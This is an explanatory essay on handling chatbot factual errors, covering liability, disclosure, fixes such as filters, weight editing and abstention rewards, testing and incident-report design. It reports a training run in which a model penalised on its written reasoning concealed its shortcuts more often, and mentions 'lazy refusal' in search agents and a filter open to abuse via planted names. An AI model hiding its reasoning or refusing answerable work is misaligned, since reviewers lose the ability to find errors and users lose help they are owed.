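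Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to remove one reason for delaying repairs. Under the rule, an injured person cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without it, a company might leave a dangerous product unrepaired for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. But a judge can admit the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes these points, showing that it controlled the product or could have taken the precaution.

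Rule 407's feasibility exception could easily apply to an AI company. If the company tells the jury that nobody could have prevented the false answer, the claimant may be able to show that its engineers made a change a week later that prevented similar errors. The rule also protects the repair more clearly than the investigation behind it, and many federal courts have admitted post-accident reports. If Moffatt had sued in an American federal court, the rule would probably have excluded the chatbot's update as proof of negligence, but not the employee's remark about "misleading words".

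Companies often ask lawyers to run the inquiry. Attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. A related doctrine protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a claimant can still demand the log containing the wrong answer.

Two American data breach cases show when courts let companies keep incident investigations confidential. After a breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same one without any lawsuit. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. After a breach in 2013, the retailer Target had one team investigate for ordinary business reasons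 and another inform its lawyers. In 2015 a court let Target keep most of the second team's work confidential.

A postmortem resembles Capital One's report because engineers write postmortems after every serious incident and share them widely. A company could copy Target and run a separate legal inquiry, but the legal team may end up with the frankest account. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often restricted who could see the findings and told investigators not to recommend improvements, which removes much of a review's value. The interviews can't establish how often this happens or how many later breaches it causes.

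Secrecy can also hurt a company in European courts. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court can presume that the product was defective. The rules cover injuries and property damage but not harm to reputation, and it is unclear whether a false answer alone makes software defective.

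### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

Hospitals have tested the fear of disclosure more thoroughly than any software company. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors, explaining what had happened and offering compensation when its care had been unreasonable. It continued to defend care that it considered reasonable. Allen Kachalia, Samuel Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

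| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36%, lawsuits by 65% and total liability costs by 59%. This is the best-known evidence against the lawyers' fear, but it has serious limits. The study covers one health system without a comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period. One of the researchers, Richard Boothman, had led the programme. The system also employed its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could offer money without anyone else's agreement.

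Kachalia and colleagues (2018) addressed the first of these problems by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that did not. Some of the four had more favourable trends in new claims and defence costs, most other measures showed no clear change, and liability did not worsen at any of them. The sample was small and the four hospitals chose to take part, but the results suggest that Michigan's success was not just due to chance, although chance may explain how large it was.

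Apologies alone may not have the same effect. Many American states have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) studied claims against doctors in one specialty and found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits, and increased them for doctors who did not regularly operate. One possible explanation is that an apology alerts patients to an error without giving them anything for it, but the researchers could not observe who had apologized.

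In 2007, David Studdert and colleagues predicted, from a simulation based on experts' estimates, that disclosure would increase litigation, because many injured patients never sue and many do not know about the error. The Michigan and Massachusetts results count against the prediction for hospitals. But a patient usually knows that something went wrong, whereas a person whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal may not. Telling 3,000 such people could produce claims that would otherwise never have been made. Those people would have good reason to complain, so a company could hardly argue in public that it should stay silent to avoid their claims.

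Hospitals also deal with one patient at a time and can estimate the cost of an injury, while there is no accepted price for a vote lost because of an AI system's error. An AI company could test how disclosure affects complaints, claims and cancellations by notifying a randomly chosen half of the people affected by a minor error immediately and the rest a month later. Delaying notice of an urgent or serious error would be wrong.

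### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation handles candour about mistakes separately from compensation for accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

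The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports the following year. A pilot sends NASA an account with a detachable strip bearing the pilot's name. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the strip as proof of the report and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

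The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the violation within ten days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The programme has collected around two million reports and issues alerts about hazards they describe.

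The number of reports shows that people will report their own errors if they trust the recipient and benefit from reporting. It does not show how many accidents the programme has prevented, because there is no control group and aviation adopted many other safety measures in the same decades. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people presumably report mainly to avoid a penalty.

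A similar programme for AI could collect accounts from engineers who noticed a fault before launch, or from a deployer's staff who caught a wrong answer in time. The accounts would need to go to a body that could not fine the company or sell it anything. But an injured person could not use the programme to find out what happened. Someone defamed by a chatbot needs a named company to admit a specific error, and a database of anonymous accounts can't provide that.

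### Blameless for employees, responsible as a company?

Several of these cases support the view that a review can spare employees and still hold the company responsible. The Air Canada tribunal did not ask which employee had set up the chatbot, and the Munich court held Google responsible because Google alone controlled the technology. At Michigan, the health system often accepted legal responsibility itself, which spared individual doctors. If the company pays no matter who made the mistake, it can compensate the victim without first finding a culprit, and an engineer can speak frankly without getting a colleague blamed. The cost also falls on the organization that can pay for better tests.

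The case against blameless reviews starts with American libel law, which sometimes requires a plaintiff to identify who was at fault. To win damages, Starbuck must show what particular people at Google knew, and his lawyers can question them under oath whatever Google has promised them. A blameless review protects employees only from their managers, and even that protection may not last, because a company that has just lost a large lawsuit will be tempted to dismiss someone.

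A deeper objection to blameless reviews is that some failures result from decisions. OpenAI launched its over-agreeable version of GPT-4o after testers had told the company that something felt wrong. If a review attributes that decision to "the launch process", it may protect the executives who set the priorities, and who may also control the review. People harmed by the product could reasonably see "blameless" as a way for those in charge to excuse themselves.

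The case for sparing staff from punishment is stronger for ordinary mistakes, such as connecting a chatbot to an outdated page. Punishing the engineer responsible would do nothing for the injured person and would teach colleagues to keep quiet. The case is much weaker for lying, destroying records or knowingly leaving a dangerous error in place, which is why the aviation programme excludes crimes and waives penalties only for inadvertent violations. Someone other than the reviewers should decide whether an exception applies, or every interview will feel like a disciplinary hearing.

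Senior managers should also get less protection than junior staff. If the person with authority to delay a launch heard a warning and went ahead, the review has to include that fact, even if it names nobody. Colleagues and journalists can often work out who that was. An executive who accepts a risk on the company's behalf can fairly be expected to defend the decision in public.

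## How findings should change the system and its training

Even if a review doesn't blame the engineer who connected a chatbot to an outdated page, it still has to stop the chatbot from repeating the error. People who handle complaints usually want to fix the specific falsehood at once, because the next voter who asks needs the right deadline today. Many researchers would rather fix what makes the model produce falsehoods, since a company that corrects them one at a time will never finish. Kalai and colleagues, for example, want developers to stop scoring models in ways that reward guessing.

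A company can make both quick fixes and deep ones, because the quick ones take minutes and the deep ones take months. But engineers have limited time, and the fixes have different side effects, which can include new false answers.

### Blocking the answer

The fastest fix is a filter that blocks any chatbot output on a list. In late 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter, which cut off the model's output before the user saw it. The practice probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was in fact the whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements, according to the technology site TechSpot. ChatGPT was also blocked from naming Jonathan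 Turley, a law professor it had linked to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

The filter made it hard for ChatGPT to repeat these stories, but it also blocked legitimate questions. 404 Media reported that typing one of the names anywhere in a conversation produced an error message and ended the chat. Users couldn't ask about Hood's work as mayor, and people who shared a blocked name were affected too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* adds that the filter may be open to deliberate abuse. For instance, someone might put a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarizing it.

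The filter also covered only OpenAI's own apps. Willison noted that it did not affect the API, so another company's chatbot using the same model could have repeated the bribery story.

A block is reasonable for a few days if a claim is dangerous or defamatory, but it should target the claim, not the name, and it needs an end date. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", but TechSpot found that five other names, including Hood's, still stopped the chatbot.

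### Correcting the source or the instructions

If a retrieved page caused the error, as in the voter-deadline example, the obvious fix is to correct the page. A deployer that owns the page can do this in minutes, which also improves every other answer that draws on it. If someone else owns the page, the deployer can exclude it from the search and tell the owner.

Kalai and colleagues point out that better sources don't prevent every error. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a model that training rewarded for guessing is still likely to guess. Search also may not help with miscalculation. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. A model could similarly retrieve Arizona's current rule and still miscount the days.

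The team can also change the system prompt, for example by adding the correct deadline. This works immediately, but a prompt can hold only a limited number of corrections, and each new line can affect unrelated answers, as Anthropic found when it limited the length of Claude's messages.

Telling a model not to guess is less dependable than giving it a specific fact. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option to reply "I don't know". The models typically gave that reply less than 1% of the time, while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. At the highest penalty, 100 points, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, while one that declines every question would score zero.

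Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had slightly more success with four newer models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions when the prompt set a higher penalty for wrong answers, but all four still scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points. The better models released since then may follow such instructions more closely.

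### Editing the model's weights

If the falsehood is in the weights, the developer can try to change it there. The classic method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. To find where a model stores a fact, they scrambled the subject's name in the input so that the model lost the right answer, then restored its internal calculations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The decisive places were in the middle layers, at the last word fragment of the name.

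Each of those layers contains a large grid of weights, *W*, which ROME treats as a lookup table. Suppose a developer wanted to correct the story about Hood. The model turns his name into a list of numbers, called the key, *k*. Multiplying *W* by *k* gives a second list, the value, which carries information about Hood to later layers. The edit has two steps:

1. Search for a new value, *v*, that makes the model describe Hood as the whistleblower.
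2. Replace *W* with *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ. The software chooses the list *u* so that *u*ᵀ*k* equals one, while *u*ᵀ times most other keys is close to zero.

The new grid returns exactly *v* for Hood's key and nearly the same output as before for most other keys, so the edit should leave most unrelated facts unchanged.

The edit may also leave related facts unchanged. If the model also links Hood to the bribery case under the name of the company involved, that link has a different key, so the edit barely changes it. The chatbot might then call Hood a whistleblower when asked about him, but still name him when asked who went to prison over the scandal.

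Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) called these consequences "ripple effects" and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. According to the 2025 survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, methods that changed the weights passed fewer than half of the tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Newer methods have improved on some of these tests but not on others. *SUIT* (2025) introduces a method of the same name and compares it with two others on 100 edits. MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit tries harder to protect other knowledge. In the table, the example is an edit that gives a company a new chief executive:

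| Test after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, using another name for the company | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that follow logically from the new one | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| "Where was the company's chief executive born?" | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| "Who runs the company that makes this phone?" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated facts about the company | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The edits concerned well-known subjects, which are especially difficult to edit, so the methods may work better on obscure people. But some edits fail even before the ripple tests. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), 18 to 99 out of 100 edits passed the first check, depending on the model and method. A version of MEMIT often failed because most of the names were made up of several word fragments.

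*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change with the edited one. This is sensible, but it only helps with consequences that the rules cover. For now, an edited chatbot could pass the obvious test but still give the false answer to less direct questions, which would make the error harder to find. Putting a correct statement in the prompt is usually safer than editing the model.

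### Fine-tuning on corrections

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. A developer could fine-tune a model on corrected versions of every false answer that its reviews had confirmed, but this can cause new errors.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models on questions and answers, varying the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that fitted what they already knew, and their hallucinations increased in proportion to the number of new facts they learned. A common explanation is that examples containing new facts train a model to state things for which it has no basis.

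Later research suggests how training on new facts can cause other errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned October 5 as one state's registration deadline might therefore start giving October 5 for other states. The same paper cites evidence that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar examples. If those answers were confident dates, the model will probably give a confident date again.

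This evidence favours using fine-tuning to teach habits, such as checking a page's date or admitting uncertainty, and keeping facts that may change in retrieved documents. Kalai and colleagues summarize Gekhman's results as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise, so a team that tests only after a short round of training could miss the harm from longer training.

### Changing what training rewards

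Correcting a model's individual wrong guesses does not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute persistent guessing to scoring under which a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

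*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2). At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 90%, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the model should answer.

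The scoring rule also affects which safety measures look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company that cared about its ranking would have reason to reject it. When the prompt announced a one-point penalty for errors, the same measure raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

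These experiments changed the tests, not the training. Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into reinforcement learning, and a small model trained on difficult mathematics problems gave these results:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Wrong answers | Effect on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | Almost no "I don't know" |
| 1 | 6.25% | 87.6% of all answers still correct |
| 10 | 2.75% | 34% "I don't know" |

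The moderate penalty seems worthwhile because it nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by only about one percentage point. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, however, a penalty of 20 led the model to decline every question. An "I don't know" can still be useful if the software then asks again or passes the question to someone else. Asking one of the puzzle models again after it declined raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

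A museum and an election office need different thresholds, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. Early attempts to train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated mostly failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in training. The software compares several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are wrong and half are "I don't know". The rewards are −3 and 0 with a penalty of 3, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. Both pairs become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no more effect than the smaller one.

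He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards for the highest targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. When they raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, their smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This was a real improvement, but accuracy was still about 9 percentage points below the 90% target.

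Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence as a number. The reward includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between that number and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The deployer can then set its own confidence cut-off.

Rewards for admitting ignorance can also make a model unhelpful. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply when training did not penalize needless refusals. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that search for information, which drift towards "lazy refusal" because declining is easier than completing a multi-step search. Its method adjusts the reward for declining to each question's difficulty and lowers it when refusals become too common.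 *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining could significantly reduce wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

With a penalty of 1, Mohamadi's puzzle model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so its refusals depended on its chances of success. This suggests that a more basic objection to such training is too strong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models have no mechanism for estimating what they don't know, in which case no reward could teach them when to decline.

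Unlike a hard puzzle, which is recognisably difficult, an outdated deadline looks just like a current one. A model whose training text repeats last year's date may state it with high confidence, and a penalty for errors won't make it decline to answer unless training also lowers that confidence. Changing the rewards therefore helps much more with guesses than with stale facts. It can also disturb other behaviour, as it did with GPT-4o, so the developer has to test far more than the error that prompted the change.

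Someone must also choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one and that a single penalty treats all errors alike, although getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong is worse than expanding an acronym incorrectly. An incident review can help with this choice because it shows how a particular kind of error affected people.

### Retraining

The most thorough fix is to train a new model on corrected and more recent text. Results from Gekhman and colleagues support the view that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, so it is a better time to add new facts than fine-tuning. But only the developer can train a new model, the process takes months, and the deadlines may change again before the next election.

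Retraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting a falsehood from the training text may not remove it from the model. A single incident will therefore almost never justify retraining, but the developer can add the review's finding to its plans for the next model.

### Matching the fix to the cause

Replays can help a company choose between these fixes:

| What the review found | Fix at once | Longer-term change |
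|---|---|---|
| The error mostly disappears without one page | Correct or exclude the page | Make the search favour current pages |
| The model gives the same wrong answer without any page | Put the right fact in the prompt | Improve the text for the next model |
| The wrong answer varies from run to run | Send users to an official source | Change the rewards for guessing |
| The error began with an update | Restore the old version | Find out which change was responsible |

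The people who want to fix the particular falsehood are right about the outdated page, since no change in rewards will update a county's website. Guesses need the deeper changes that others want, because correcting one person's birthday won't correct anyone else's. Nobody knows which kind of failure is more common, but a company could find out for its own chatbot by counting how many reviews end in each row. If the answers varied in most reviews, the company would have a strong reason to spend less time on individual corrections and more on training.

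### Testing that the error stays fixed

Engineers run a regression test on every later version of a system to check whether a past failure recurs. The simplest test, which repeats the original question with its recorded input, is too narrow because a fix may work for one wording and fail for others. Chatbots in the ISD study showed similar variation, handling direct questions about Utah's ballots better than broad ones.

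Engineers should therefore write paraphrases, translations and indirect questions, such as "Can I still register on October 9?", before they start on the fix. They should keep some of these out of training and prompt adjustments. If the chatbot then answers the familiar wordings correctly but fails on the held-out ones, it has learned to answer specific wordings without learning the fact. Questions about related facts, such as other states' deadlines, would catch errors that fine-tuning can introduce there.

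The test also has to count needless refusals. Suppose a chatbot gave 93 right answers and seven wrong ones in every 100 before the fix, and now gives 50 right answers and says "I don't know" 50 times. The fix eliminated the seven wrong answers, but also 43 right ones. That might be acceptable if the chatbot refers all 50 people to the county's website, but not if it gives them nowhere else to look.

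A clean result doesn't prove that the error is gone. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so engineers can treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

| Result | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| No failures in 200 runs | 1.5% |
| No failures in 3,000 runs | 0.1% |
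| One failure in 3,000 runs | 0.16% |

The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. Running one wording 3,000 times shows very little about other wordings, so the engineers should sample wordings in roughly the proportions users type them.

A company that tested for 500 past failures and ran each test 3,000 times would have to generate and check 1.5 million answers before every release. It could reserve the 3,000 runs for errors that might seriously harm someone and run the other tests 200 times. Each test also needs an owner and an expiry date, because a test written for the 2026 deadline, if still in use in 2028, would fail a chatbot that gave the correct date.

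### Keeping the evidence out of training

The locked questions, like other evidence, are useful only as long as they stay out of training. Reviewers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it noticed an old date or ignored a warning. If a developer penalizes bad reasoning directly, the model may simply stop writing it down.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning, apparently by accident. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled.

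A chatbot trained this way could give as many wrong deadlines as before without logging the doubts that would have helped reviewers find the cause. It is safer to reward or penalize only the final answer. Even that may affect the reasoning indirectly, so reviewers should check periodically whether the reasoning still helps them predict errors.

### Who decides, and when is the case closed?

A correction in the training data can affect every product that uses the model, and it is much harder to withdraw than a correction on a web page. Reviewers should therefore confirm the right answer against a primary source, such as the text of the law, before anyone considers training on it. A finding that depends on opinion shouldn't enter the training data as fact.

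The training team can propose a method and estimate its side effects. A named manager with the authority to delay a release should then approve or reject the change and record the reasons. Reviewers shouldn't make this final decision because they may know little about how fine-tuning or a new reward would affect the rest of the model. A deployer can change its own pages and system prompt, but it has to ask the developer to change the weights. Developers could promise to answer such requests by a fixed deadline, like the one for responses to NTSB recommendations.

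The user's privacy also limits what a developer should train on. A complaint often contains the whole conversation, including details that have nothing to do with the error. The developer can instead write a new question that tests for the same error, or ask the user for permission. Corrections about a named person need particular care, because training a model on many sentences stating that Holmen did not kill his children could strengthen the link between his name and the crime.

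A case about a false answer should stay open after engineers release the fix, although they often close tasks at that point. Someone who did not make the fix should run the locked questions on the product that people use. Testing the API would not have revealed ChatGPT's name filter, for example, because the filter existed only in the apps. The team should then check a sample of real answers for a few weeks, since users will ask questions that no tester thought of. If the error returns in a later version, the team should reopen the original case so that its history shows which fix failed.

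A case with a temporary fix should stay open until engineers have replaced or removed the fix. Otherwise a filter meant for a few days can stay in place for years because nobody remembers that it was temporary.

For a serious failure, an outside reviewer could write the locked questions and keep them from the company until the final test, so that the company couldn't train on them, even by accident. But a hosted chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the company will have a copy of every question as soon as the reviewer asks it. The reviewer would therefore need new questions for each later version.

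## What a credible report should contain

Once engineers have repaired a chatbot, someone has to write down what happened for people who weren't involved, such as the misled voter, a regulator or engineers at another company. A company could adopt one of the forms that several organizations have designed for reporting AI incidents. But these forms also cover car crashes and biased hiring tools, and none suits a false answer very well.

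### The existing forms

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD. It draws on 88 candidates from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It keeps the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and adds 19 to fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Anyone can fill in the form, including the person harmed, which may be why the system's name and version are optional. The steps to reproduce the incident are also optional, although someone investigating a false answer would need them most.

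*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a list of contents for compulsory reports. Companies would attach technical documentation of the model and its training data, describe the safeguards already in place, and state whether the people harmed were users. The list also divides severity into seven factors: how badly the harm affected people, how many it reached, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, whether it fell mostly on one group, whether it is reversible, and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output. The last factor is especially relevant to false statements about people who have never used the chatbot, since they can't opt out.

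The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for providers of high-risk systems. It has a single open field for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, and it leaves the root cause to the final report. Providers estimate only how many users were affected. For Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, that number would be zero, because the police were not users. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) said it wanted to align its system with the OECD's wherever possible, but the OECD's form covers a much wider range of affected people.

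The Commission's draft form ends with a statement that submitting it does not imply a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. That disclaimer is reasonable in an early notice to an authority, but in a final public report it would leave the voter unsure whether the company admitted giving her the wrong date. A company can admit that error without conceding negligence.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarizes the Commission's separate form for the most powerful general-purpose models. Providers must describe the chain of events, the available evidence and the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. They must also report related patterns, such as near misses, and record anything they don't yet know. The firm notes that the form lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

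Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD, CSET and Commission approaches and wrote a template that fixes several of these problems. Reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, count users and non-users separately, and label dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did before they suggest causes. One weakness is that the template requires every reporter to give the model's version, which users can seldom see. This conflicts with Sidhu and colleagues' own principle of initially requesting only what a reporter can reasonably provide.

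| Form | Version of the system | People affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues | Optional | Optional; groups and numbers | Chosen from a list, such as "direct cause" or "human error" |
| Dixon and Frase | In the attached documentation | Users and non-users | Technical and other factors, listed separately |
| European Commission, high-risk systems | Software version | Users only | Likely cause first, root cause later |
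| General-purpose models, as summarized by act legal | The model involved | The victim or affected group | Root cause, with inputs and outputs |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Required | Users and non-users, counted separately | Suspected factors, from a list and in words |

None of these forms has a field for the correct answer, which reviewers need to judge how bad a false answer was. Neither the OECD's form nor the Commission's has a specific field for whether anyone has told the people affected, or for who could change the investigators' findings.

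The forms have these gaps because they are meant to help an authority spot patterns and decide which incidents deserve a closer look. A report on a factual failure should also let someone outside the company check its conclusions and let the people who were misled find out what happened to them.

### What to include, and why

The report should quote the question and the false answer, then give the right answer with a primary source, such as the election law for a question about voting. Exact quotes are needed because a phrase like "outdated voting information" could describe an error of one day or one month. If the source is a web page, the company should save a copy, because the page may change.

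The company should also report how it found the error and how long that took, counting from the first false answer rather than the first complaint. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A long delay suggests that the company has no such channel or that nobody reads the reports it receives.

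Another team can replay the question only if the report identifies the system. The report should include the relevant parts of the system prompt and the retrieved pages, along with the versions and settings that Ezell and colleagues want in every report.

The report should then estimate how many people received the false answer, and give a range and the method used. The labels that Sidhu and colleagues propose are a good start, but "estimated: 2,800" looks more precise than it is if the true number could be anywhere from 1,700 to 4,600.

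The report should list harm separately because many people who receive a wrong date never act on it. This entry should distinguish confirmed cases from estimates and include people who never used the chatbot but were the subject of a false answer or heard one from a user. It should also show when the harm ended. The template by Sidhu and colleagues defines the end of an incident as the date the system returned to normal. But a voter with the wrong deadline in her calendar is still misinformed after the repair, so the report needs both the repair date and the date the company told her.

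Each contributing factor should come with a grade of confidence and the access behind it. In the example by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the invented financial firm grades each claim in its report by access. But good access doesn't guarantee good evidence. A developer with the weights may have only a weak statistical link to a training document, while a deployer without them can show by replays that a web page raised the error rate. The grade should therefore depend on the test:

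- high, if investigators changed only this factor and the error rate changed by more than chance would explain;
- medium, if the records or tests support the claim but other explanations remain;
- low, if the claim is plausible but has no direct evidence.

"No fault found" should also be an acceptable result, because investigators who must always name a fault will eventually wrongly blame a page or a colleague. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes a system that worked as designed and still produced a harmful output.

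The report should list what the investigators could not examine, such as deleted logs, a retired version or documents the company withheld, and give the reason for each. Otherwise readers may assume that the investigators checked everything and found nothing wrong.

The people affected will first want to know whom the company told, when and how, and what redress it offered. If the company told nobody, the report should explain why. For each action to prevent a recurrence, the report should give a responsible team, a date and a test that shows whether the action worked.

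Readers also need to know who investigated, who paid them and who could edit the text, since the investigators' independence depends on these terms.

The report should end with a dated log of every change to its findings. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing records so that any unauthorized alteration is detectable, which would let a later reviewer confirm that the evidence behind a revised finding is the original. Under the EU's code, companies keep incident documents for at least five years, according to act legal, giving them time to record harm that emerges months later.

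### A model report

The table shows a report on the case of the hypothetical voter who asked for the registration deadline. In this version, the deployer is a voter information website that rents its model from an AI company. The replay figures are the same as before, and the other details are also invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Second version, November 24, 2026. Severity level 2 |
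| False statement | On September 30 a voter asked for the last day to register. The chatbot answered October 13 |
| Truth | October 5. Source: state election law, checked on November 4 |
| How we found it | The voter complained on November 3, 50 days after the search began returning an outdated page. Our monitors missed the error |
| System | Model 4.2, search tool 1.9, temperature 0.7. We kept the voter's full input; the annex has the relevant parts |
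| People who received it | About 2,800 of the 40,000 who asked between September 14 and November 4 (95% range 1,700 to 4,600). Estimated from 200 replays, assuming that the voter's question was typical |
| Harm | Confirmed: the voter registered on October 9 and could not vote. Her brother, who never used the chatbot, relied on the date she gave him and could not vote either. Other cases: unknown |
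| Factor, high confidence | An outdated county page made the error more likely. False answers fell from 14 to 2 in 200 replays when we removed it. Access: logs and prompts |
| Factor, medium confidence | The page caused this voter's false answer. Same evidence, but the numbers are small |
| Factor, medium confidence | The search did not favour recent pages. The settings confirm this, but we have not tested a different setting. Access: search settings |
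| Factor, low confidence | The model's weights caused the remaining errors. Access: none to the weights |
| Not examined | The model's weights and training data, which the AI company did not share; other wordings of the question |
| Notice and redress | On November 4 we excluded the page. On November 6 we wrote to account holders who had asked: "The registration deadline was October 5. Some of our answers gave a later date." We apologized to the voter and her brother and helped them check their registration for the next election. We cannot restore their votes |
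| Actions | Search team: favour current election pages, by December 11. Test: no false deadline in 3,000 runs with varied wordings. Support team: send voting complaints to an engineer within a day, from November 9. Test: monthly check of 20 complaints |
| Investigators | Two of our engineers. A university researcher checked the records for a fee of $5,000, which we paid. We could redact personal data but not findings |
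| Revisions | November 13: first version. November 24: added the brother's case; lowered our confidence that the page caused the voter's answer from high to medium |

The first version gave the same grade to the claim that the page made the error more common and the claim that the page caused this voter's answer. A company will be tempted to merge the two because "an outdated page gave you the wrong date" is a much simpler message.

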